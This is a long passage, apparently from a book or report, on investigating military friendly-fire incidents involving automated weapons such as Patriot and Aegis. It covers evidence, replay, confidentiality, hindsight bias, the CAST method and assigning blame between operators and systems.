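Someone has to protect the evidence before anyone restarts a computer or moves a switch. For accidents that involve more than one service, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, last amended in 2019) requires the service that owns the site, or the nearest one, to secure it and let nobody disturb it except to rescue people. At a weapon console, that means photographing the switches, copying the logs and recording the software version. A ship under attack cannot go without its consoles for a week, so the crew may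 have to replace the storage drives and keep using the consoles.

Witnesses should give their accounts separately, before they compare memories or see any recording. If the *Vincennes* crew had watched a replay before testifying, some of them might have "remembered" the airliner climbing, and Fogarty could not have contrasted their accounts with the tapes.

An authority then appoints the investigators. *DSA 01.4 Investigations* sets out how the Defence Safety Authority, Britain's military safety regulator, does this. A unit reports a death, serious injury or near miss by telephone, and a form follows. Investigators are on standby to travel anywhere in the world, though in a war zone they may have to work from the nearest secure place. Their short first report helps the regulator's director general decide whether to open a service inquiry.

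A military authority appoints a service inquiry, the successor to the board of inquiry, to establish what happened and why. The panel usually has three members, with specialist help on law and human factors. It delivers initial findings after four to six weeks and briefs the director general every month. It can also issue an interim report at any time if it finds a way to prevent a repeat.

The panel's central task is to build a single timeline from several recordings, which requires aligning their clocks. In the earlier missile example, a friendly aircraft's turn became visible at 25 seconds, and 32 seconds was the last moment when a launch would have been useful. Suppose the officer gave the order to fire at 32 seconds, but the voice recorder's clock was 10 seconds slow. The order would appear at 22 seconds, and an officer who had ignored the turn would seem to have given the order before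 it was visible. A fast clock could make a blameless officer look careless. Investigators can correct the error if both recordings contain the same event, such as the sound of a launch.

Once investigators have established the timeline, they can replay the engagement and write a provisional report. *RA1420 Issue 8*, a British military aviation rule, lets the main organisations involved check the report for factual errors. This catches mistakes, but it also lets an embarrassed organisation argue for softer wording. The final report goes to the bereaved family, then to ministers and any coroner, and then around the armed forces, about 12 months after the inquiry began. A redacted version usually follows for the public.

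### What a replay needs

A replay requires at least six kinds of record, and each has mattered in a real case:

| Record | What it can establish | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and IFF replies | What the system had to work with | *Vincennes*: the airliner was climbing |
| Software version and settings | Which rules produced the label | Tornado: the missile criteria were too broad |
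| Mode and weapon status | What would happen if nobody acted | F/A-18: "ready" meant "fire" |
| The picture on each screen | What an operator could have seen | F/A-18: accounts still conflict |
| Operator inputs | What each person selected, changed or ordered | *Vincennes*: the IFF range setting stayed near the airfield |
| Voice circuits and radio | What people told one another | *Gettysburg*: calls to stop had no effect |

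With all six, investigators can feed the recorded sensor data into the same software, see whether it produces the same label, then change one input and run it again. A replay like this could test the Tornado board's conclusions that a valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement and that a delay would probably have changed the label.

The software version matters because an update can hide the fault. If a battery receives new software two days after an incident, the new version may label the aircraft correctly in a replay. Investigators who did not know about the update would conclude that the operator had ignored a correct display.

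Even a perfect replay cannot show what the operator was looking at. Investigators know which track mattered and can watch it alone, while the crew that fired on the Tornado was reportedly monitoring up to 50 tracks. A fairer test is to replay all the tracks at normal speed for other trained crews, without telling them which one to watch.

### Why one incident gets several inquiries

After USS *Gettysburg* fired on American jets, the Navy opened three investigations. According to *Navy's vice chief speaks out on friendly fire* (Breaking Defense, 2025), one was a legal inquiry into the incident, another examined the strike group, and in the third the Naval Safety Center compiled safety lessons. Their purposes conflict, because people are less likely to admit a mistake to someone who may punish them for it.

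American rules keep safety and legal investigations apart. After any friendly-fire incident, the Department of Defense requires the combatant commander, who runs American forces in a region, to open a legal investigation, which collects evidence for discipline, lawsuits and public release. The military service that suffered the greater loss normally carries out a separate safety investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent another accident. Nobody assigned to the safety investigation may work on the legal one.

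Suppose an operator approved an attack without checking the target's altitude, because everyone in the unit skipped that check. Admitting this could end the operator's career, but investigators need to know, since other crews may be skipping it too. A safety investigator can promise to keep the statement confidential. The promise must be explicit and documented, and investigators may not offer it routinely. Commanders cannot use the statement to discipline anyone. But if the operator repeats it to the legal investigators, that second statement has no such protection.

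Besides testimony, the secrecy covers the safety investigators' own findings, their view of the causes and their recommendations. A service's safety centre can release a version without identifying details, but not if the incident is so well known that readers would recognise it anyway, which probably rules out the *Gettysburg*. Findings can become public once an incident is more than 30 years old, so those on the Patriot shootdowns could emerge in 2033.

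The arrangement probably makes witnesses more candid, but it leaves outsiders unable to check whether the safety investigators and the lawyers agreed about the cause. A few senior members of Congress, however, can read but not publish parts of a safety report. A judge in a criminal trial can order limited disclosure if the accused could not otherwise get a fair hearing. Safety investigators who find that a crime helped cause the accident must suspend their work and preserve the evidence.

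Britain has relied more on limiting how testimony can be used than on keeping findings secret. At the time of the Tornado inquiry, the law in *Part II Discipline and Trial and Punishment of Military Offences* (2005) barred courts-martial from using evidence given to a board of inquiry against anyone. The ministry could therefore publish the board's conclusions without giving prosecutors testimony they could use at a court-martial. *The Armed Forces (Service Inquiries) Regulations 2008*, which govern today's inquiries, also restrict the use of evidence. The Defence Safety Authority has consulted on stronger protection, similar to that in civil accident investigations, but its full response was still pending in March 2025.

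#### Possible breaches of the law of war

A safety investigation does not decide whether an attack was lawful. The Pentagon's Directive 2311.01, issued in 2020, requires commanders to report an incident up the chain of command if credible information suggests a possible violation of the law of war. Noam Lubell, Jelena Pejic and Claire Simmons wrote the main international guidance, the 2019 *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*, for the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy. The *Guidelines* recommend criminal investigations for suspected war crimes and administrative ones for other violations. Both kinds should be independent, impartial, thorough and prompt.

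The distinction between criminal and administrative investigations matters when software contributes to a mistake. An honest error about a target is not usually a war crime, because most war crimes require intent, so a criminal investigation may end quickly. In an administrative investigation, investigators can also examine whether the force took every feasible precaution. In the Minab case, that would include asking why nobody compared a decade-old database entry with a recent photograph. If the only inquiry is criminal, it may clear every individual and leave the database uncorrected.

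### Independence and openness

Under the American rule, the service with the greater loss leads the safety investigation. Its investigators have a strong motive to find the shooter's mistakes and less reason to look for faults in their own aircraft. If the rule had applied to the F/A-18, the Navy would have investigated an Army missile. The combatant commander also has to endorse the report before it goes to the safety centre, which is awkward if the commander's plans were among the causes.

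Britain gives investigators more independence from commanders. The Defence Safety Authority's service inquiries are the only ones convened by someone outside the military chain of command. *RA1420 Issue 7* says panel members should also come from outside the chain of command involved, and the president should usually come from another service. However, the president is typically a lieutenant colonel or equivalent and may have to criticise generals.

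The Tornado board depended on co-operation from the United States, whose missile had killed the airmen. It worked in parallel with the U.S. Army's investigations, and the two sides shared information openly. The Ministry of Defence credited this co-operation for the accuracy of the board's account. Under current American rules, such co-operation can make it harder to promise witnesses confidentiality. The two countries would normally form a combined board, and American investigators could make that promise only if every partner gave the testimony similar protection.

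Public disclosure also varied widely. The Ministry of Defence published a six-page summary of the Tornado findings, one of a series that it writes for non-specialists and presents to Parliament, according to its *Service Inquiry (SI)* (2013). The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and the findings in its public version fill about three pages. The Navy released a much longer investigation of the *Gettysburg* but removed names and punishments. U.S. Fleet Forces Command would say only that "appropriate accountability actions have been taken".

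Leaving out names does little harm to anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but without the punishments it is harder to judge whether the Navy treated senior and junior people alike. Outside researchers lose the most when technical material is withheld, but there is a good reason to withhold some of it. An enemy who knew exactly what Patriot classifies as a missile could fly in ways that don't meet the criteria. Publishing how often the system was wrong would reveal less. Reviewers with security clearances can check the rest, as the Defense Science Board did, though the public then has to trust their conclusions.

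### Flight PS752: a state investigating itself

Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the safety investigation. This rule put Iran in charge of investigating the crash of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which its own Revolutionary Guard shot down with missiles on 8 January 2020, shortly after the plane left Tehran. All 176 people aboard died. Iran had attacked American positions in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation. It admitted the shootdown only after Canada, which lost 55 citizens, announced that it had intelligence about a missile.

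Iran's accident board published its final report on the downing of PS752 in March 2021. It found that the missile unit's radar was misaligned, which led the operator to mistake the airliner for a threat, and that he fired without the permission he needed. In Fox and Van Themsche (2021), *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, Canada's Transportation Safety Board called this explanation plausible but unsupported by evidence. Iran's report did not explain how the radar became misaligned, how well trained the operator was, or why he had no contact with his superiors. The Iranian board considered military activities outside the scope of an Annex 13 investigation, and the Canadian board disagreed.

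Canada had little power to fill these gaps. Two of its investigators spent six days in Tehran, and it later sent people to Paris for the flight recorder readout, but they were not allowed to listen to the cockpit recording. Iran did not hand over the recorders until 20 July 2020, more than six months after the crash, although the rules call for a readout without delay. Transport Canada's *Background Overview of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* also criticises Iran for failing to keep track of the evidence and to protect the crash site, which was bulldozed before investigators arrived.

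The main question was why the operator fired. The flight recorders could not have shown this, because they recorded the airliner and not the missile unit. Investigators would have needed the unit's alignment settings, display and radio traffic, which only Iran could have supplied.

Canada then assigned a team of civil servants to examine everything else, including classified intelligence, videos that Iranians had posted online and the technical specifications of the weapon. The team reported in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) that the evidence was consistent with a misalignment of 105 degrees, which the operator had probably failed to correct during the six hours the unit was in place. An airliner climbing away from the airport to the southeast would have seemed to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The team also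 knew of nothing to contradict Iran's statement that the operator fired without approval.

The two countries therefore largely agreed about the final minutes but disagreed about what led up to them. The Canadian team concluded that the operator would never have targeted the airliner without a series of earlier failures. Iran had stationed missile units on high alert beside an international airport, kept the airspace open and given airlines no warning.

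A critical outside team from Canada also found the misalignment likely, which makes it more credible. But that team was not neutral either, because Canada was seeking compensation, and nobody outside the government and its allies can check the classified evidence. The prime minister's introduction accused Iran of "recklessness, incompetence, and wanton disregard for human life", stronger language than the team used in its main findings. Iran rejected the report, according to Rudaw's *Canada says Iran reckless in downing Ukrainian flight*. No independent investigation has had full access to the evidence.

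Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have since taken Iran to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency responsible for the convention. The Council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction in March 2025. Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice the following month, and the appeal paused the case, according to PS752 Justice, a website that follows the proceedings. The Council and the court can decide whether Iran broke its obligations, but they would have difficulty finding out what was on an operator's screen five years earlier.

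Victims' families also campaigned to change the investigation rules. Radio Farda, a Persian-language news service, reported in June 2026 that their association had announced a forthcoming amendment to Annex 13. A rule that stopped a state suspected of firing from leading the investigation would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the new investigators would still be unable to examine a military console if that state refused to provide it.

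### How long publication takes

| Incident | Date | Investigation's conclusions made public | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | 3 July 1988 | 19 August 1988 | Under 7 weeks |
| Lohatla | 12 October 2007 | January 2008 | Under 4 months |
| *Yuugiri* | 4 June 1996 | October 1996 | Under 5 months |
| *Gettysburg* | 22 December 2024 | 4 December 2025 | About 12 months |
| Tornado | 23 March 2003 | May 2004 | 14 months |
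| Flight PS752, Iran's final report | 8 January 2020 | March 2021 | 14 months |
| F/A-18 | 2 April 2003 | December 2004 | 20 months |

Iran had issued several earlier reports on Flight PS752, the first a day after the crash, according to Transport Canada. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on Minab almost eight months after the strike.

The slower investigations did not produce clearer answers. Fogarty's was the fastest and remains the most detailed, largely because he had the ship's tapes and a surviving crew. The F/A-18 inquiry took the longest, and its subject is still the most disputed. More time cannot recover data that nobody recorded, but seven cases are too few to prove that good recordings matter more than time, and governments were under very different political pressure to publish.

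Other crews need a warning long before the public gets a report. Even a British panel's initial findings are due only after four to six weeks, which would have been too late for the pilot of the F/A-18. American rules let investigators send an urgent message to other forces once the combatant commander has endorsed it. Such a message will rest on incomplete evidence and can create new dangers, as the order to put Patriot's launchers on standby did.

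Three weeks after the *Gettysburg* incident, Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, told a conference that it was too early to discuss details because investigators were still gathering facts. That is a good reason to avoid public speculation about who was to blame, but it does not justify a delay in telling other ships about a faulty IFF system, which the Navy can do before deciding who was at fault.

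### When the software has learned from data

The Tornado board could examine Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and judge that they were too broad. Software that has learned from examples may have no written criteria to examine. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, called weights, which investigators cannot read as rules. They have to study the software mainly by running it, so they need the exact model that was in use during the incident.

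The model in use during an incident may no longer exist when investigators need it, because a supplier can replace a model on its own servers without anyone at the military base touching a computer. Saving every version is not especially expensive, since a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. The military also has to save the settings and instructions used with the model, since changing those can change its answers as much as a new version would.

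Some models are partly random and can give different answers to the same input. Suppose a model mislabels a particular school as a barracks in 2% of runs. An investigator who replays the case once will almost certainly get the right answer, and may wrongly conclude that the software was not at fault. The investigator would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. The system should therefore record each answer when it gives it, so that nobody has to reconstruct it.

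Targeting software also draws on databases that people keep editing. If staff correct a school's entry the day after a strike, investigators will see the corrected version. They need a dated copy of the entry as it stood at the time of the strike, along with the software's ranking of the target, the evidence each reviewer opened and how long they spent on it. If a language model was involved, they need the full text it received and produced. If investigators later ask the model why it recommended a target, it will generate a new answer, which may not match how it produced the recommendation.

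Training data can help explain an error that a replay has reproduced. Suppose a model labels a friendly jet with a broken IFF transponder as hostile. Investigators could count how many training examples show friendly aircraft that gave no IFF reply. If there were almost none, the model may have learned to label aircraft that don't reply as hostile. Investigators could test this by running the same track through the model with and without a reply.

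Much of the material investigators need belongs to the supplier. The Department of Defense lets contractors see some confidential safety information if they sign a non-disclosure agreement, but those provisions don't cover what a contractor must hand over. A supplier's engineers often understand the system best, and Raytheon briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot's performance in 2003. But those engineers work for a company that could lose sales if the software was at fault. South Africa's defence minister said the manufacturer of the gun involved at Lohatla had not told the country about an earlier failure abroad.

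Investigators should be able to run the saved model themselves instead of relying on the supplier's tests. A government can most easily secure that right in the original contract, along with access to the training data and a minimum period for keeping old versions. After an incident, the supplier has more to lose by agreeing, and the version that made the mistake may already be gone.

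## Deciding whether the operator or the system was at fault

With good records, investigators can establish that an operator approved an attack on a friendly aircraft, and can even reproduce the wrong label that prompted it. They must still decide whether a competent operator should have refused. Several official bodies examined Patriot's record in 2003 and disagreed about the causes, largely because they were looking for different things.

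### What each Patriot inquiry blamed

| Inquiry | Main causes | Verdict on the operators |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Central Command, on the Tornado | The aircraft's failed transponder | Followed the rules, no negligence |
| Royal Air Force board, on the Tornado | Eight contributory factors, five of them about Patriot | Followed the rules |
| Defense Science Board, on Patriot in the whole war | Unreliable IFF, poor sharing of information, an over-automatic design | Trusted the system, as the Army had trained them to |
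| Army Research Laboratory, on both shootdowns | Years of decisions about design, testing and training | Trusted the system too much, for the same reason |

Central Command gave the narrowest answer. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement when they fired. Nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder, which suited the American side because the transponder was British. However, the source is a short news release, and the full findings may have gone further.

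The Royal Air Force's board listed eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence:

- Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles;
- the rules of engagement for those missiles;
- Patriot's firing doctrine and crew training;
- the battery's operation without a direct link to headquarters;
- Patriot's IFF procedures;
- the fault in the Tornado's IFF;
- aircraft routes and airspace control;
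- misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

The board did not rank these factors, but it was more certain about the missing Mode 4 reply and the early shot than about the flight route, which it said might have been different if planners had considered where the batteries were. The crew have a good defence because they followed the rules of engagement. However, the board judged that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft, which is a serious criticism of whoever wrote them.

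The Defense Science Board looked beyond any single crew. According to McCarthy's (2013) summary of its report in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, Patriot, Aegis and the radar aircraft could not always share what each had detected. Patriot was also designed to defend against heavy missile attacks, so much of it ran without operator input.

The Army Research Laboratory's study began with a complaint from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, about operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train. They traced the problem to Patriot's design. Designers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operator, paying little attention to what those tasks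 were, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or how they affected the reliability of the whole system. The uncorrected classification faults, rote drills and inexperienced crews described earlier then made the problem worse.

Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, because others had made the important decisions years earlier. His account explains well why such a mistake was likely, but it is less useful for explaining why one happened on a particular night, since crews with the same training and equipment also made the nine correct engagements.

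Shares of the blame need not add up to 100%, because causes overlap. Suppose a battery has a 20% chance of shooting down a friendly jet when the jet's IFF is broken and the crew has learned to fire early. Repairing the IFF alone would cut the chance to 1%, and teaching the crew to wait would alone cut it to 4%. The repair removes 95% of the risk and the training removes 80%, which add up to 175%. Finding that one of these causes contributed therefore doesn't make the other less important.

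### The reprimand over the F/A-18

The published findings on the Tornado cleared the people who fired on it, but one operator in the F/A-18 case came close to being formally blamed. An Army board advised a general to reprimand the battalion's tactical director, who had ordered the launchers brought to ready. According to Hawley, the board faulted him for not ending the engagement, having found that there was enough evidence to do so after the missile's launch.

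Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the finding "an obvious example of hindsight bias", the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. He also argued that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. Hindsight bias matters only if the evidence was unclear, but poor training could excuse the director either way.

The board had some grounds for its view, because a radar aircraft was tracking both jets as friendly. But to use that information, the director had to realise that his order had launched a missile, doubt a track that two batteries and his own headquarters had accepted, find the contrary evidence and get an abort order through, all while the missile was in the air. No public account gives the missile's flight time.

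The battalion's data recorders were reportedly not working either. If so, the board had to reconstruct the displays partly from the memories of people who already knew that the target was a Navy jet. Hawley's suspicion is reasonable in those circumstances, but "obvious" is too strong, because the board could still have judged the evidence correctly and Hawley gives no details of what it relied on.

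### How much hindsight distorts judgement

In a classic experiment, described in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. People rated whichever outcome he reported as more likely, and it also affected which facts in the account they considered relevant. In further experiments, people could not set the outcome aside when he asked them to, and were largely unaware of its effect.

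Professionals reviewing their peers are a closer match for a military board. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who judged the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Researchers call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it ends worse.

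Telling a board to ignore the outcome may not help. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked one group of participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told another group that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. About a quarter of the first group thought the precaution was justified, while more than half of the second thought the city was negligent to go without it. Warning participants about hindsight made no significant difference.

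These effects can be modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault et al., 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Knowing the outcome will change investigators' judgment in some close cases, but it won't always lead them to find a blameless operator negligent.

Hindsight can also make explanations that blame the system seem more convincing. Hawley described the Patriot shootdowns afterwards as "incidents waiting to happen", but he has an unusually good answer to the charge of hindsight because he had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. A senior specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. However, it predicted the kind of failure, and a crew could not have used it to work out which track to doubt.

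### A fair test of what the operator could have known

Warnings about hindsight do little, so the people judging an operator should ideally not know how the engagement ended. Investigators can start by listing what the operator could see and hear, second by second, up to the last moment when a stop would have worked. Information held by another unit counts only if somebody had sent it or the operator had time to ask for it. Investigators can then put trained crews through the same situation, as in the replay described earlier.

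The replay also needs to include real attacks. Suppose investigators show ten crews the F/A-18 engagement mixed with nine engagements of real missiles. If eight crews abort the engagement of the jet and let the other nine go ahead, there is reason to think the director was at fault. If the same eight also abort four of the nine real interceptions, they were only more cautious than he was, and their caution would have left the troops they were defending exposed to missiles.

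Small tests can mislead in the operator's favour too. If none of the ten crews spares the jet, the proportion of all trained crews who would have spared it could be as high as 26%, because at that rate there is still about a 5% chance that none of the ten would, (1 − 0.26)¹⁰. The test should also take place soon after the incident, because crews who have since heard about the shootdown, or had better training because of it, are no longer comparable. Even in a prompt test, crews in a simulator are not afraid that a missile will kill them.

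An operator is most clearly at fault if he or she had the information, enough time and a working control, and most comparable crews would have acted. The air-defence adviser aboard the *Vincennes* had a weak defence on the first point, because the correct altitude was on the readout in front of him. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a much stronger defence, because they had no direct link to headquarters, received no IFF reply and had been trained to fire early.

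### Tracing a mistake upwards with CAST

If most trained crews would make the same mistake, investigators need to find out who put them in that position. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a method for this. She argues that investigators who work backwards along a chain of events usually stop when they reach a person, because it is hard to find the event that caused the person's decision.

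Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organisation sends orders and limits to the level below and receives information back. Every controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a *process model*, its picture of what it controls. Accidents most often happen when that picture is wrong. A controller may then omit a necessary action, take an unsafe one, act too early or too late, or stop too soon. Sometimes the order is right but the level below does not carry it out.

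A system can shoot down a friendly aircraft without any part malfunctioning. Patriot's computer applied its missile criteria to the Tornado as programmed, and the crew's decision to fire would have made sense if the object had been a missile.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) is the version for investigating accidents. McCarthy, who was Leveson's student, applied its nine steps to the Tornado:

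1. **Define the system and its hazards.** A friendly aircraft was within range of a battery, the battery did not recognise it as friendly, and the battery attacked it.
2. **State the safety constraints.** Forces must identify friendly aircraft correctly, avoid launching at them, be able to end a mistaken attack, and coordinate air and ground activity. Keeping all friendly aircraft out of range was impossible, because both forces had to operate in the same area.
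3. **Map who controlled whom.** A joint headquarters in Qatar stood above separate air and land commands. The Tornado's wing came under the air command, and the Patriot battalion and its battery came under the land command.
4. **List the events leading to the loss.** The Tornado began its descent, the system labelled it a missile, an IFF query brought no reply, and the crew fired.
5. **Examine the equipment and people directly involved.** The battery depended on Mode 4 alone to recognise friends, and no cockpit warning told the airmen that theirs had failed.
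6. **Move up the structure.** At each level, ask why people allowed the failure below them.
7. **Examine communication and coordination.** The battery lacked IFF codes and a full picture of the airspace, and planners had not coordinated flight routes with the missile units.
8. **Look for a drift towards greater risk.** Commanders had knowingly let the battery operate before its communications equipment arrived, so that it could protect troops.
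9. **Make recommendations.** These covered every level, from the cockpit warning to the joint headquarters' policies.

The sixth step takes up most of the analysis. It asks what people at each level believed, as well as what they failed to do:

| Level | Failure | Belief behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew | Did not recognise the Tornado as friendly | A missile was attacking, and Mode 4 would reveal any friend |
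| Tornado crew | Did not show that they were friendly | Their IFF was working |
| Patriot battalion | Did not narrow the missile criteria or provide another means of identification | IFF would be enough |
| Royal Air Force wing | Did not check every IFF mode, or check replies in flight | The ground check was enough, and the cockpit would show any later fault |
| Joint headquarters | Did not require fuller IFF checks | The ground check was enough |

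All five levels relied on the same equipment, which helps explain how a single fault, probably in a power supply, could defeat precautions that had seemed adequate to each of them. This finding is more useful than "the IFF failed" because it also identifies who could have added an independent safeguard.

McCarthy's analysis also implies that the mistake was easiest to prevent before the engagement. He judged the radio relay to headquarters too slow for checking a track in the last minute, but the battalion could have used it earlier to tell the crew to enter narrower missile criteria by hand. With those criteria, the computer might never have produced the label that the crew needed to doubt.

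Some of these conclusions are inferences. McCarthy worked mainly from published summaries, and he offers the battalion's belief only as a possibility. He also assumes that a British missile unit, which regularly checked departing aircraft, either failed to check the Tornado's IFF or failed to report that it was not responding. The unit logged no fault, so the IFF may have worked at take-off and failed later. The Ministry of Defence found no firm evidence that the IFF replied at any point in the flight, but that does not prove it never did.

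CAST is also a poor guide to discipline. McCarthy found failures at every level he examined and did not rank them. He lists "blame is the enemy of safety" among Leveson's principles. The method is designed to explain decisions rather than to judge the people who made them, so a commander deciding whether to remove an officer needs a different test.

### Who should answer for an automated weapon

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone", which she explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). It describes a human operator who absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the public and the courts still look to blame the person nearest the controls, even when automation has taken over most of the control.

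One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a control room light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Many accounts nevertheless stressed operator error. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and handed control to pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude. The pilots did make serious mistakes, so her argument there is about how much of the crash those mistakes explain.

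The Patriot cases fit her argument only partly. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case fits it well, because the board wanted to reprimand him for a missile launch that his order caused but he did not intend. But the official inquiries into the Tornado shootdown cleared the Patriot crew. The main scapegoats there were the dead airmen, whom early news stories accused of missing their route or forgetting to switch on their IFF.

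If everyone followed the rules but the rules were bad, a military inquiry can also fail by clearing everyone and holding nobody responsible for the rules. None of the published findings on the Tornado names a person who should be held responsible for the missile criteria.

Defenders of command responsibility reply that somebody must always answer for a weapon. U.S. Navy regulations call a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship "absolute", even when the officer delegates authority. This responsibility is broader than the criminal-law doctrine of command responsibility, which covers commanders who fail to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. A captain can train the crew, demand repairs and restrict a weapon that seems unreliable. If captains could excuse any mistaken shot by blaming the software, they would have less reason to learn about its faults.

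This reply is weak because responsibility for a ship is not the same as personal fault. Removing a captain does not repair a faulty IFF system, and a captain who expects punishment for every failure may hide small ones. But the two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Elish objects to blaming people who have little control, and commanders usually have more than operators do. Applied consistently, command responsibility also applies to the people above the captain who chose the equipment, the training and the mission.

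### The verdict on the *Gettysburg*'s captain

The Navy's investigation of the *Gettysburg* is a good test of both views because the investigators blamed the captain most heavily but also documented weeks of equipment failure. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes their finding that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and The Aviationist, Task & Purpose and The Washington Times give the same wording. The War Zone has "neither responsible nor prudent", which is probably a copying error, since the other four agree and "reasonable" makes more sense as a standard for judging a decision against the information it was based on.

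Hindsight could have affected the verdict because the investigators measured the captain's decision against the "totality of information available" to him, and some of that information may not have reached him. They also found that he had low awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning, and real missiles had attacked the group that night. He has a partial defence if he is judged only on what he knew in the minute of the two shots.

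The longer passage quoted by The War Zone gives better support for the verdict. The investigators considered the faulty IFF, the problems with the Link 16 data link and the crew's poor proficiency, and concluded that the captain had been able to understand and reduce both the technical and the human problems. This conclusion concerns the preceding weeks as much as the final minute, and hindsight is less of a problem in judging those weeks because the failures had already happened repeatedly.

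Some of the causes were beyond the captain's control. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF software fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. The Aviationist reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had reduced the group's joint training.

The ship's commander could have made the IFF less dangerous without repairing it. He could have made sure that every new watch knew it was unreliable, and required another source of identification before firing on an unknown track. Crew members had not properly reported the system failures up the chain of command, so his share of the blame depends partly on how much he knew about them. If nobody had told him, he is less to blame for not taking these precautions, though he was still responsible for how his ship reported faults.

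According to Air Force Times, he told investigators he was "surprised" when the strike group reassigned its returning strike jets to defend against missiles and drones, and he had called his superiors to object. It counts in his favor that he noticed a problem with the plan and spoke up, but he also knew that friendly jets were doing an unplanned job near his ship, which was a reason to be more careful about unknown tracks.

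His superiors share the responsibility. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote when he signed the report, "I failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group. He said an accurate assessment would have led to more questions and better support. The investigators also found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. The Navy's short public summary, from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, mentions only poor training, backup and cohesion. It leaves out the captain's decision and the failed equipment, so anyone who read it alone would not know that either the captain or the system was at fault.

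Overall, the evidence supports the finding against the captain, but not that he was the main cause of everything that went wrong. He had far more control than a Patriot operator, so he is a weak example of a moral crumple zone. He would be a better example if only he and his crew suffered consequences, but the public cannot check whether that happened. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him in January 2025, while The Washington Times says he finished a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not show whether the Navy fired him for cause. A senior official said the Navy had taken action across "all the operators involved" but felt no obligation to publish the results.

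## Correcting the system and testing the correction

Mechanical faults are the easiest to correct and check. Once South Africa's army knew that a pin could break, inspectors could look inside each of its 48 guns. Crew behavior is harder to check. Relieving a captain does not repair a ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, and even a repair does not show that the next crew will hold fire. Inspecting a missile battery cannot show whether its crew will believe the next false label, so testers have to show crews some false labels and count how many they act on.

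### Patriot after 2003

The quickest correction was the Air Force's rule that batteries needed its permission for every shot. Hawley reported that the rule was still in force in 2017. It made Patriot much less useful against missiles, so the Army still had to make the system safe enough to use without the rule.

The Army's main technical response was a new software version, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), which addressed many of the faults that appeared during the war. The Army also tested a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, similar in concept to the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. If the idea worked, the center would take over the decision to fire. Hawley explained in 2007 that the Army was implicitly accepting that "two people inside a van" could no longer run engagements.

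A cruiser is an awkward model for avoiding mistaken attacks. The *Vincennes* in 1988 and the *Gettysburg* in 2024 both had full combat information centers when they mistakenly fired on aircraft. A larger team can gather more evidence, but its members can also repeat a wrong label to one another until everyone believes it.

#### The operational test

One unit trained with PDB-6 from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 and then used it in an operational test, in which ordinary soldiers run the equipment under realistic conditions. Hawley's team, which evaluated the human side, saw before the test began that the soldiers were completing their scheduled training events without reaching the required level of performance. The soldiers also spent too little time on air battles and got poor feedback.

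During the test, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were "still all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. So were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, tracks that the system had matched wrongly, and lost network connections. Many of the human errors of 2003 also recurred.

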